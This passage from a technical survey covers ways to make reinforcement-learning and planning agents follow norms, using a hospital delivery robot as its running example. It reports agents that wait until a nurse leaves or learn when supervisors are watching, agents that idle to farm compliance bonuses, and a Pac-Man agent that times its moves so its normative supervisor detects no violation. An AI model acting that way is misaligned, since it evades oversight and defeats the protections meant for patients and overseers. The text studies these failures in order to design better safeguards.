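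The difference grows if the robot can see who is around. Suppose a nurse is standing by the door and will leave in one step, after which the chance of detection drops from 50% to 10%. Entering now is worth 5.5, taking the corridor is worth 6, and waiting one step before entering is worth −1 + 8 − 0.5 = 6.5. So the best policy is to wait for the nurse to leave and then enter. Drivers in Baum and colleagues' comparison behave the same way, slowing down before a speed camera and speeding up after it.

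They also argue that a robot in training is penalised for a violation only when someone or something registers it. A planning robot can apply a penalty to every entry because its model specifies which moves violate the norm. A robot that learns by trial and error depends on a supervisor or a sensor to subtract the points. If supervisors notice three entries in ten and deduct 5 points each time, the robot loses an average of 1.5 points per entry, less than the 2 points it gains by entering, so it learns to enter. Supervisors would have to deduct more than 6.67 points each time to prevent this, and the robot could still learn to tell when they were watching.

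Predicting whether violations will be detected is more useful for working out how self-interested agents will respond to a set of rules than for designing a considerate robot. Much of the later work on the model studies such agents. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) introduced the name "normative Markov decision process" in an article about electronic contracts. Before signing a contract, a company's software agent should be able to estimate its value and how likely the company is to breach it. Their example is a simulated market for aircraft engines, in which a manufacturer evaluates sets of contracts with airlines and parts suppliers.

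The 2012 version, described in *Representing and Evaluating Electronic Contracts with Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2012), attaches norms to states instead of actions. A norm is a set of states that the agent must be in or must avoid. A sanction combines a penalty with a forced transition to a state where the offender obeys the norm or has fewer options. An algorithm finds the states that violate each norm, so the agent can calculate the risk of a violation under any policy. For example, the policy that sends the robot through the patient room on one delivery in a hundred has a risk of 1%.

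Attaching norms to states suits the patient-room rule, which is about where the robot is. It is less convenient for norms about how the robot acts, such as announcing itself when it reaches the nurses' station, because the robot ends up in the same state whether or not it announces itself. The designer would have to split the station into two states to tell the cases apart.

### The cost of enforcement

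Watching for violations also costs money. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi (2014), in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, simulated agents travelling along lanes, with a norm that set the direction of travel in each of eight lanes. The agents knew the chance of detection but couldn't see one another. An agent caught going the wrong way paid a fine and had to turn round. The researchers varied the detection probability from 1% to 13% and ran each simulation for a million time steps. With ten agents, the system's profit (its income from fines minus the cost of monitoring and sanctioning) was highest at a detection probability of 3%. But the researchers warn that with so little enforcement, self-interested agents may get in each other's way so often that the norms become useless. A hospital that judged its monitoring by the fines it collected could likewise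 monitor too little.

These agents knew the true detection probability. *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) studies what happens when an agent is wrong about it. The agent crosses a grid of 25 cells with a no-parking cell in the middle. Stopping there earns 0.5 points if nobody notices and loses 1 point if somebody does. Eleven agents each learned the best policy for a different detection probability, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, and then all acted in a world where the true probability was 50%.

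The agents that had underestimated enforcement did worse than they expected. For instance, an agent that had learned to expect no enforcement would expect 0.5 points for stopping, when the true average is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25. The agents that had overestimated enforcement got what they expected and had no reason to change. Meneguzzi and colleagues say that these agents could have earned more by parking illegally, but with these payoffs that is true only if the chance of detection is below about one in three. They also suggest that an authority could exploit overestimates by watching newcomers closely and relaxing once the newcomers have formed a high estimate.

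The same asymmetry would appear in the hospital with a fine of 5. A robot that expects detection 30% of the time, when the true rate is 50%, enters the room, is fined more often than it expected, and can correct its estimate. A robot that expects 50% when the true rate is 30% stays in the corridor, so it never learns that entering would have been worth half a point more. This protects the patients' privacy, but only because the robot overestimates the chance of detection.

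*Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) compares a self-interested agent with one that always complies, while varying the fines and the chance of detection. The difference in their rewards measures how much an agent gives up by obeying. In the hospital, a compliant robot always earns 6 points. A self-interested robot earns 8 with no enforcement and 6.5 if it risks a fine of 5 with 30% detection. With 50% detection it takes the corridor too, and earns 6. Obeying the norm therefore reduces the robot's reward by 2 points, half a point or nothing, depending on how well the hospital enforces it.

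### Why bonuses for compliance fail

A designer could reward compliance instead of penalising violations. Suppose the hospital robot earns a bonus b for every step, whether a move or a wait, that doesn't violate the patient-room norm. The corridor route has four compliant steps, so it is worth 6 + 4b. The room route has only one, the move out of the room, so it is worth 8 + b. The robot prefers the corridor if b is greater than 2/3.

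But waiting at the pharmacy also complies with the norm. Each wait loses 1 point and earns b, so if b is greater than 1, the robot can collect points without limit by standing still, and it never delivers the medicine. Only a bonus between 2/3 and 1 works. At 0.8, for example, the corridor is worth 9.2, the room route is worth 8.8, and each wait loses 0.2 points overall.

A bonus of b for every compliant step is equivalent to a penalty of b for every violation plus a fixed reward of b for every step. Because the robot controls how many steps its delivery takes, the fixed reward encourages it to take longer. If all deliveries took the same number of steps, this reward would add the same amount to every policy and make no difference. Even the bonus of 0.8 works partly by reducing the penalty for each step from 1 point to a net 0.2, which makes the robot more willing to take any detour, including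 those that serve no norm.

On urgent deliveries, where the robot loses 5 points per step, the bonus would have to be between 3.33 and 5. No single bonus works for both urgent and routine deliveries. A bonus of 4 would keep the robot out of the room on urgent deliveries but make it wait forever on routine ones, whereas a penalty of 11 keeps it in the corridor on both.

Adding more norms makes the problem worse. Suppose the hospital had ten prohibitions with equal bonuses, and the robot would never break nine of them anyway. Each bonus would have to be between 0.095 and 0.1. If the hospital then added an eleventh prohibition with the same bonus, the robot would gain more reward by waiting than it lost, and it would stop working. Malle and colleagues reject rewards for mere compliance because a robot satisfies countless prohibitions at every moment, for example by not crashing into objects,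 and would accumulate infinite rewards. They propose only penalties, for violating a prohibition or failing to obey a prescription.

A restraining bolt gives a learning agent extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a logical formula. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows that in some settings no such bonus works. In the experiments, agents got stuck in cycles, and the paper uses a small example to explain why.

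A merchant in a simulated world earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. It can get ore from a rock and wood from a tree, but a norm forbids taking wood. The designer adds a bonus r to the reward for every step in which the merchant has not broken the norm. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, where it can fight its way out or try to escape, which always fails. After 15 failed attempts, it has taken the maximum damage and loses 50 points.

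Taking the wood earns 50 points immediately and another 100 at the market six steps later. To make the merchant leave the wood alone, the bonus it would forgo has to be worth more than this:

r > 50 + 100γ⁶

Staying in the dangerous area complies with the norm and earns the bonus for 15 steps, while the journey to market earns it for only 10. For the merchant to make the journey, the five extra bonuses have to be worth less than what it earns from the ore plus the 50 points it avoids losing:

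r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸ (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

With a typical discount factor of 0.9, r would have to be both more than 103.14 and less than 59.99, which is impossible. Depending on the bonus, the merchant takes the wood or stays with the bandits, whichever gives more reward, but it never makes an honest trip to market.

Lowering the discount factor to 0.8 could help, because any bonus between about 76 and 123 would then satisfy both conditions. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that a designer may already have tuned the discount factor to the merchant's main task. With the lower factor, a sale ten steps away would also be worth 11% of its price instead of 35%.

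Their solution is to penalise violations instead. In this example, a penalty for taking wood has the same lower limit of 103.14 but no upper limit, because staying in the dangerous area no longer earns anything. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) uses the rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing to explain the logical side of the problem. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a car rewarded for satisfying the rule would earn the reward on every empty road.

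The penalties still have to be the right size. In their case studies, Neufeld and colleagues found values by trial and error, such as 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for refusing to hand over goods when attacked there. Their later paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), treats each norm as a separate objective, which lets an algorithm calculate how large the penalties have to be. That algorithm needs a small number of states and actions, so Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler could not use it when they trained neural networks to play the arcade game Pac-Man under norms. Instead, they searched for suitable penalties by trying out samples.

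### A common scale for goals and norms

A penalty tuned this way measures what it takes to change the agent's behaviour in one environment. Few people would say that refusing to hand over goods is 24 times as bad as entering a dangerous area. A penalty of 3 for the hospital robot could mean that staff only mildly dislike the short cut, or that the designer stopped raising the penalty once the robot took the corridor. Someone who moves the robot to another building would need to know which explanation is correct.

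To trade off goals against norms, a robot needs to measure both on the same scale. Malle and colleagues propose using deontic force as that scale. Efficiency then becomes one more norm, "Be efficient", with a force of perhaps 0.3, which makes it a mild prescription. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty for violations. Community members teach it how to balance efficiency against politeness or stopping to answer a question. At some threshold of deontic force, it would have to consult a supervisor before trading norms off.

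In the hospital, the prohibition on entering the room has a force of −0.8. If taking the corridor counts as one violation of "Be efficient", with a penalty of 0.3, the robot takes the corridor. It would do so even if the corridor were 200 moves long, because that would still be one violation. Suppose instead that every unnecessary move counts as a violation. The penalty for the corridor's two extra moves is then 0.6, and the robot still takes it, but a third extra move would raise the penalty to 0.9, and the robot would go through the room. Four extra moves would bring the penalty to 1.2, more than the penalty for breaking any prohibition on the scale, so the robot would break even the strongest one to avoid them.

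The 2020 chapter gives no formula for how much inefficiency counts as a violation, and it leaves a full test of the model to future work. Any such formula would set how many extra moves the robot should make to avoid violating a norm, which the penalty w already does. Multiplying all rewards and penalties by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so a designer can rescale a norm penalty of 8 points and a penalty of 1 point per move to 0.8 and 0.1 without changing the robot's behaviour.

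The proposal does change where the numbers come from. The designer asks nurses how much delay they would accept to keep the robot out of an occupied room, rather than asking how large a penalty will produce the right route. If they say eight moves, the penalty for entering is eight times the penalty for one move, and the same ratio applies in another building where people feel the same way. The robot can also record the strength of each norm, so if the staff later relax the rule, someone can change that number without changing the rest of the model.

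Treating efficiency as a norm creates a problem for norms that no practical gain should outweigh. Baum and colleagues would let another norm override such a norm, but would not let the robot's task do so. Once "Be efficient" is a norm, a backlog in the pharmacy counts against a patient's privacy on the same scale as a medical emergency, but with a smaller weight.

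## Norms as constraints on the robot's behaviour

With a constraint, the robot looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep norm violations within a set limit. No amount of extra reward makes up for exceeding that limit, whereas a large enough gain will outweigh a penalty. The effect of a constraint depends heavily on whether the designer limits the average number of violations, the number in any one shift, or each single action.

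### A cap on expected violations

A constrained MDP has several reward functions. As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains, one of them sets the objective and the others restrict what policies can do. For a norm, the second function can simply count violations:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the total task reward for a delivery, C is the number of violations, E is the average over chance outcomes, and d is the cap. Each additional norm can have its own count and cap.

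Suppose the hospital sets d to 0.25, so that the robot may enter an occupied patient room on at most one delivery in four, on average. If the robot enters with probability p, it averages 8p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 2p points and p violations per delivery. The best choice within the cap is p = 0.25, which earns 6.5 points on average. The robot therefore chooses its route at random at the pharmacy, with these probabilities. A plain MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, but a constrained MDP may not. In the hospital, the best policy that respects the cap and has one fixed action per state always takes the corridor and earns only 6 points.

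Value iteration cannot find the 6.5-point policy, because it chooses the best action in each state separately, while the cap concerns how often the robot enters overall. The standard method is a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns here are the state-action frequencies x(s, a), the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s during a delivery. (*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the same idea, expressed as a probability distribution, the state-action occupation measure.) The robot must leave each nonterminal state as often as it arrives there:

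Σₐ x(s, a) = start(s) + Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) × x(s′, a′)

Here start(s) is 1 for the pharmacy, where the delivery begins, and 0 elsewhere. The hospital has eleven unknowns and five of these equations. Waiting counts as leaving a state and arriving back in it, so it cancels out, and the pharmacy's equation becomes x(enter) + x(corridor) = 1. The robot leaves the patient room as often as it enters, so each use of the room earns −1 + 9 = 8 points. Each use of the corridor earns 6. Waiting only loses points, so the best solution contains none, and the program reduces to this:

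maximise 8 x(enter) + 6 x(corridor), with x(enter) + x(corridor) = 1 and x(enter) ≤ 0.25

The solution gives frequencies of 0.25 and 0.75. Dividing each frequency by the total for its state gives a policy, under which the robot at the pharmacy enters with probability 0.25.

A cap works better than a very large penalty when the robot sometimes breaks a norm by accident. If someone pushing a bed forces the robot into an occupied room on one corridor run in a hundred, a penalty of 1,000 points makes it refuse all deliveries, whereas a cap of 0.01 lets it take the corridor every time and deliver the medicine. But with a cap of 0, no policy that delivers the medicine is acceptable, so the designer has to know how often the robot will be forced to break the norm in that building before choosing the cap d.

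### The price behind a cap

Many algorithms handle a constraint by turning it back into a penalty. They use the Lagrangian, which subtracts λ points for each expected violation above the cap:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ (E[C] − d)

The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is the same as solving an ordinary MDP with a penalty of λ per violation. In the hospital example, L is 6 + 2p − λ(p − 0.25). If λ is below 2, the robot's best policy is to enter every time, and L is 8 − 0.75λ. If λ is above 2, its best policy is never to enter, and L is 6 + 0.25λ. The right multiplier is the one that minimises this maximum value of L. Here it is λ = 2, where both expressions equal 6.5, the value of the constrained policy.

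The multiplier equals the 2 points the robot saves by breaking the norm, which was also the threshold for a penalty. The hospital can use it to work out how much reward the robot loses because of the norm. For example, raising the cap from 0.25 to 0.26 would gain 0.02 points per delivery.

However, a penalty of 2 does not produce the constrained policy, in which the cap makes the robot enter the room one time in four. With that penalty, the room route and the corridor are both worth 6 points, so entering always, never or one time in four are all equally good. With a penalty of 1.99 the robot always enters, and with a penalty of 2.01 it never does.

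Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give another example, in which an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It can stay in an area but not at the base. The right policy is to choose each move by tossing a fair coin. No fixed set of rewards for being in the three places guarantees this behaviour, because only equal rewards make the right policy optimal, and with equal rewards, staying in one area forever scores just as well.

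Caps and penalties also have different effects when the task changes. Suppose that on urgent deliveries, entering the room saves 10 points. A robot with a fixed penalty of 5 enters on every urgent run. A robot with a cap of 0.25 on urgent runs still enters on only one in four, and its multiplier rises to 10.

Suppose instead that one cap of 0.25 covers all deliveries, and that a quarter of them are urgent. The robot then earns the most by entering on every urgent run and no routine one. Any penalty between 2 and 10 would give the same policy, and the robot doesn't need to randomise. But if only a tenth of the deliveries are urgent, the robot uses its leftover allowance on routine runs, where each entry gains 2 points. A cap permits any violation within the allowance, however little the robot gains from it. It also doesn't distinguish a medical emergency from a backlog at the pharmacy, since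 both can make a delivery urgent.

A learning robot usually doesn't know the right multiplier in advance, so it adjusts λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĉ − d))

Ĉ is the number of violations it has just observed, and η is a step size. The multiplier rises when the robot exceeds the cap and falls when it stays below. With η = 1.2 and an update after every delivery, an entry raises λ by 0.9 and a corridor run lowers it by 0.3:

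| Delivery | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Route | Room | Room | Room | Corridor | Corridor | Corridor | Room |

From the third delivery on, the pattern repeats every four deliveries, so in the long run the robot enters on one delivery in four. But the multiplier never settles at 2. If an engineer stopped the updates after any delivery and kept the current policy, the robot would either always enter or never enter.

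Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some policy stays strictly within the limits, an agent that keeps updating its multipliers while it works will satisfy the constraints in the long run and earn close to the best possible reward, even if no single policy it uses along the way is good. They therefore make the multipliers part of the state. The agent learns in advance what to do for every value of λ, and it keeps updating λ after training. In the hospital, the multiplier then records how much of its allowance the robot has used so far.

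### Keeping a norm on average

A policy of entering one time in four is optimal for the constrained MDP, but it is an odd way to keep a norm. If a patient asks why the robot came through, the only answer is that it chose at random, and the patient gains nothing from the robot's having used the corridor the last three times. The norm's prevalence is a poor basis for the cap. If nine in ten people walk round, a cap of 0.1 would make the robot obey as often as they do, but people who use the short cut may have a reason or may draw complaints, and neither would justify a robot's using it at random.

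An average also does not show how violations are spread across shifts. In a shift of four deliveries, a robot that tosses its coin each time averages one entry and 26 points. It makes no entries in 32% of shifts, one in 42% and two or more in 26%. A second robot could enter exactly once in every shift, and a third could enter on all four deliveries in one shift and then make no entries in the next three. All three robots have the same averages, so the linear program rates them equally.

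To limit entries in each shift separately, the robot has to remember how many it has already made. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises every run that goes over the limit. With an infinite penalty, the agent may only use policies under which no run can exceed the limit. For the hospital, recording whether the robot has made no entries, one, or more than one would triple the number of states.

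### An experiment with limits per episode

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested how much difference this makes. They trained software agents to play Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources and fight monsters. In the main test, the norm was not to kill harmless animals, which are an easy source of food, though agents could grow plants instead. An agent trained without the norm killed at least one animal in 95% of episodes (complete games).

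They compared four methods of training:

- fixed penalties for violations, in some versions with an early end to the game
- a weighted sum of game score and violations, with a range of different weights
- a Lagrangian constraint on the average number of violations, with the multiplier updated during training
- an objective that judges each episode by its own total

The per-episode objective gives an episode with game score R and v violations the value

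u = g(v) × R − ρv

For a budget of one violation, the factor g(v) is 0.998 when v is 1 and 0.002 when v is 2, so an agent that exceeds the budget loses nearly all credit for its score. Each violation also carries a small penalty ρ, which was 1 for this budget. The agent maximises the average of u over episodes rather than calculating u from average scores and violations, so good behaviour in one episode cannot make up for bad behaviour in another.

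In a hospital shift of four deliveries, u would be 24 with no entries, about 24.9 with one and about −1.9 with two, so the robot would enter exactly once. To train an agent this way, Singh and colleagues set the reward at each step to the change in u since the previous step. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the value of the whole episode. The agent also observes its running totals, because the best action depends on how much of the budget is left.

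On averages, the methods were indistinguishable. When the researchers plotted mean score against mean violations, all four lay along the same curve, and almost complete compliance lowered the score from 37 to between 31 and 32 whichever method they used. They had expected this, because an average cannot show whether violations are bunched together. The differences appeared when they took agents with similar scores and looked at single episodes, about 2,400 for each agent:

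| Method | Mean score | Episodes with more than one violation | Mean violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode objective, budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Unlike the other agents, the per-episode agent could see its running totals. As a control, the researchers gave the same totals to an agent with a weighted-sum objective. Its worst tenth averaged 1.12 violations at a score of 32.5, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a score of 32.9. The extra information alone therefore made little difference. A second control replaced the hand-written formula for u with one fitted to ranked pairs of episodes. It did no better, and it did worse on one norm because the example episodes contained too few violations of that norm to learn from.

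The gap between 1.04 and 1.14 is small. The Lagrangian agent also had a different target, an average of at most 0.5 violations, so it was not trained to stop at one per episode. The weighted-sum agent's result is much worse, but it committed nearly twice as many violations per step as the other two, and more violations overall will usually mean more in the worst episodes. In a second test, which limited cutting wood, the gap was wider, with 1.14 for the per-episode agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian one. But there the per-episode agent exceeded its limit in 10% of episodes, and one of the training runs collapsed. The experiment used a single game and three training runs per setting.

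The gate would also cause trouble in a hospital. If people pushing beds force the robot into occupied rooms twice early in a shift, each later delivery is worth about 0.015 points instead of 6, so the robot has almost no reason to deliver medicine.

The designer also has to decide what counts as an episode. If each delivery is an episode, a budget of one entry per episode would allow the robot to enter every time. Singh and colleagues recommend ordinary average constraints for resources like power or bandwidth, where using less one day can make up for overuse the day before. The patient-room norm protects each patient's privacy, which suggests a budget of zero for every delivery unless an emergency justifies entering.

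### Removing forbidden actions

For a budget of zero, the designer can delete "enter the room" from the available actions. With many norms and exceptions, it is hard to work out by hand what to delete in each state. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, automates this with a normative supervisor, a separate program that checks the agent's options before every action:

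1. It translates the current state into facts, such as "a patient is in the room".
2. It translates the norms into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties in which rules can have exceptions.
3. A theorem prover works out which of the available actions the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes these actions, and the agent takes whichever remaining action its own policy values most.
5. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor allows those that violate the fewest norms and stores a report of the situation.

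The norms can be quite abstract. For example, a hospital could forbid disturbing patients and add the rule that entering an occupied room counts as disturbing the patient. The prover would then derive that the robot must not enter an occupied room. The stored facts and rules let someone trace a decision afterwards.

Adding a supervisor to a finished policy can leave a robot stuck, as in the hospital example. At the pharmacy, entering the room was worth 8, waiting 7 and taking the corridor 6. If the supervisor removes "enter the room", the robot waits. It faces the same choice at every step, so it waits forever. Waiting was worth 7 only because the robot could enter the room afterwards. The values have to be recalculated without the forbidden action, which lowers the value of waiting to 5 and sends the robot along the corridor. Neufeld reports the same failure in Pac-Man, where the agent sometimes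 stood still after the supervisor removed its preferred move.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* measured the cost on a small Pac-Man board with one ghost. Eating the ghost earns points, but a norm forbids it. Each agent played 1,000 games after training:

| | Games won | Mean score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
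| Penalties during training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Penalties and supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation but ruined the agent's play. Penalties during training let the agent plan around the norm, and the supervisor caught most of the violations that remained.

Having the supervisor remove forbidden actions during training works less well, because the agent never tries them and their values stay at the initial 0. On urgent runs in the hospital, the corridor is worth −10 points, so if someone switched the supervisor off, entering the room would look 10 points better to the agent.

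Neufeld's agent ate a ghost in about one game in seven, even with the supervisor on throughout. Ghosts become edible when Pac-Man eats a power pellet, and the agent had learned to reach the pellet at the same moment as the ghost. The supervisor reported no violations because the ghost was not yet edible when it checked the move.

A supervisor that examines only the next action can also let an agent reach a position where every move breaks a norm. In the full-sized game, Pac-Man sometimes ended up between two edible ghosts, or in a dead end with a ghost at the entrance, and every available move counted as eating one. Neufeld proves that these are the only positions in that game with no compliant move. They were rare enough that agents with a supervisor ate between 0.02 and 0.043 ghosts per game.

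The hospital robot could face a similar problem. Suppose another norm forbids it to stop in the corridor, where it would block emergency beds. The robot sets off along the corridor and finds a trolley across its path. It can now only stop or go through a side door into an occupied room, and the norms forbid both. The violation became unavoidable when the robot left the pharmacy, but no norm forbade it to leave.

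One remedy is to add a norm against entering places where the robot might get trapped. When Neufeld forbade Pac-Man to eat power pellets, so that no ghost became edible, the agent ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. When the ban covered the whole area around each pellet, the agent lost every game, because it could no longer reach all the food it needed to win. In the hospital, a ban on using the corridor whenever something might block it would stop deliveries.

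### Obligations from demonstrations

A supervisor needs someone to write down the norms. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) derives constraints from demonstrations instead. The agent watches others who already follow the norms and applies a very cautious rule. If everyone it has seen in a certain state took the same action, it treats that action as obligatory. If they took different actions, it treats each as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden.

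The agent then learns its task by reinforcement learning, but it can choose only in states with several permitted actions. In all other states, it must take the obligatory action. If the environment is deterministic and the demonstrators followed the norms, the agent cannot break a norm even while it is learning.

The tests used a simulated supermarket, with norms against shoplifting, bumping into other shoppers and leaving a trolley unattended, among others. In the first task, the agent had to walk to the shopping baskets from a random position. The shop floor has 437 positions, or 349 without the goal and the places the agent cannot reach. After 1,000 demonstrations, the agent had an obligatory action for 278 of those 349 positions (80%). It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. On a full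 shopping trip, an ordinary learner committed more than 50 norm violations per attempt at the start of training.

The comparison leaves out the work of producing the demonstrations. They came from another reinforcement learning agent, which had trained for 2,500 attempts with a penalty of 50 points per violation. Somebody therefore still had to define the violations and choose a penalty, though human demonstrators could replace that agent.

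Most of the 278 obligations are also unlikely to be norms in the ordinary sense. The demonstrator was taking its quickest known route to the baskets, and no shopper would object to someone walking round the other side of a shelf. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one and that a "forbidden" one may only be inefficient.

In the hospital, if the robot watched ten porters take the corridor without stopping, it would correctly conclude that it must take the corridor, but also that it must never pause there, even to let a bed go past. If an eleventh porter cut through the patient room in an emergency and the state did not record the emergency, the robot would conclude that it may enter the room on every delivery. It would then learn that the short route through the room earns 8 points rather than 6, and use it every time.

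A second algorithm looks for more general obligations. It compares several demonstrations, finds the places they all pass through, and checks which facts about the agent change between one such place and the next. After comparing two shopping trips with different lists, it inferred that a shopper has to get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These obligations could apply in a shop with a different layout, unlike the rules for individual positions. But they also include a duty to buy something, because both demonstrators did.

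The method does not handle chance events. If a slip or a collision puts the agent in a state where it never saw a demonstrator, it has no permitted action. Scheutz and Little suggest that it could try actions until it returns to a familiar state, or use its more general obligations as a guide.

### Checking whole policies

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, express a norm as a condition on the probabilities of what happens under an entire policy. For the hospital, the condition might be "with probability at least 0.75, the robot reaches the station without first entering an occupied room". The agent has an obligation to see to it that the condition holds, while the reward still describes only the task.

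Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the condition and improves it one state at a time. For each state it does the following:

1. It calculates the value of every state under the current policy.
2. It calculates the probability, from every state, that the current policy will fulfil the norm.
3. For each available action, it averages the probabilities of the states that the action may lead to.
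4. It discards actions for which this average is below the threshold.
5. It switches to the most valuable of the remaining actions if that improves the policy.

The algorithm stops when it has gone through all the states without making a change. In the hospital, it could start with the corridor policy, which fulfils the norm with probability 1. Entering the room would lower the probability to 0, so the algorithm discards that action. Taking the corridor is worth 6 and waiting is worth 5, so the algorithm keeps the corridor.

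Unlike a filter on single actions, step 2 covers the whole delivery, so it can detect when an action could later force the robot to break the norm. If a trolley forced the robot through an occupied room on 30% of corridor runs, the probability of complying with the norm on the corridor route would be only 0.7, which is below the threshold. The designer would then know before the robot set off that no policy could meet the condition.

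However, step 3 can approve an action that makes the policy violate the norm, because it only measures what happens if the robot takes the action once and then returns to its current policy. Waiting once at the pharmacy and then taking the corridor fulfils the norm with certainty, so "wait" passes the check. But a robot whose policy assigns "wait" to the pharmacy waits there every time and never reaches the station. The hospital robot would not switch to this policy because it loses a point for each wait, but an agent that earned points by staying put might switch and would then break the condition. The paper's convergence proof assumes that an action which passes the check always keeps the policy within the norm. Designers should therefore also test the finished policy, as Makarova and Abbas did in their experiments.

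They also consider only policies with one fixed action per state, which rules out the coin-tossing policy. That policy would meet the 0.75 condition and earn 6.5 points, half a point more than the corridor.

A more serious limit is that the algorithm can get stuck on a poor policy, because an improvement sometimes requires changing the actions in two states together, when either change alone would make the policy worse. The algorithm was tested on two small MDPs, with four and six states, and its results were compared with the best compliant policy, found by checking every possibility. It found the best policy on the four-state problem, but on one version of the six-state problem it stopped at a policy worth 26.03 when the best was worth 78.71.

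Letting the algorithm sometimes choose a compliant action at random helped it escape. But with a stricter norm, which required the agent to reach a goal without passing through a hazard, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even at its best setting. The hospital robot has only 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 policies, so checking them all is easy, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

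Finally, someone has to choose the threshold. Makarova and Abbas anticipate the question "why not 0.51? why not 0.99?" and reply that engineers often derive such figures from the failure rates of a system's components. That works for the chance that a wheel slips or a door sensor fails. But patients and staff have to decide how often a robot may disturb a patient, and they may not think about it in probabilities.

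## Norms about sequences of actions, and norms that conflict

Suppose the hospital now lets the robot go through an occupied patient room if it knocks first. Knocking takes one step at the pharmacy, beside the door of the room, and loses a point like any other step. Knocking and then taking the short cut is worth −1 − 1 + 9 = 7 points, less than the 8 for going in without knocking but more than the 6 for the corridor.

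If the state records only location, a policy with one fixed action per state either knocks forever or enters without knocking. A robot that tossed a coin between the two at every step would enter unannounced half the time. The state needs one more bit, to record whether the robot has knocked. With a penalty of 5 for entering without knocking, the actions at the pharmacy have these values:

| At the pharmacy | Enter | Knock | Corridor |
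|---|---|---|---|
| Has not knocked | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Has knocked | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The robot therefore knocks and then enters. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, because skipping the knock saves only 1 point.

### From a rule to a product MDP

A designer can add one bit by hand, but rules with deadlines or several stages need a more systematic method. Many researchers write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. "X p" means that p is true at the next step, "F p" that p is true at some point, and "G p" that p is true at every step. "p U q" means that q eventually becomes true and p stays true until then.

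It is easier to write a formula for breaking the new rule than for following it. The formula "(not knock) U enter" is true exactly when the robot enters before it has knocked. The obvious formula for following the rule, "(not enter) U knock", requires the robot to knock at some point, so a robot that took the corridor and never knocked would violate it.

An algorithm can translate such a formula into an automaton, a small machine that takes the facts about each step as input and tracks progress through the rule. The automaton for the knocking rule has three states: "not knocked", "knocked" and "violated". It starts in "not knocked". From there, knocking moves it to "knocked" and entering moves it to "violated". It stays in whichever state it reaches for the rest of the delivery.

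The product MDP pairs each state s of the original model with a state q of the automaton. Its transition probabilities are

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, ℓ), and 0 otherwise

Here ℓ is the set of facts about the move, such as "the robot knocks", and δ(q, ℓ) is the automaton's next state. Pairing the hospital's six locations with the automaton's three states gives 18 pairs, of which the robot can reach 13. These pairs are the states of an MDP, so value iteration works as usual. The resulting policy has one action per pair, so the robot can act differently in the same place depending on what it has done before.

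### How much of the past the robot has to store

Malle and colleagues warned that building history into the state would quickly lead to a computational explosion. For rules about the robot's own actions, the product MDP partly avoids this problem. A robot with only two actions to choose from at each step has more than a million possible 20-step histories. The automaton sorts them into three groups, and the robot needs to know only which group its history is in.

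*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The name comes from a device in Star Wars that keeps droids obedient. A restraining bolt has its own sensors, which can differ from the agent's. It runs the automaton, sends the automaton's current state to the agent, and adds a reward when the agent's behaviour satisfies the formula.

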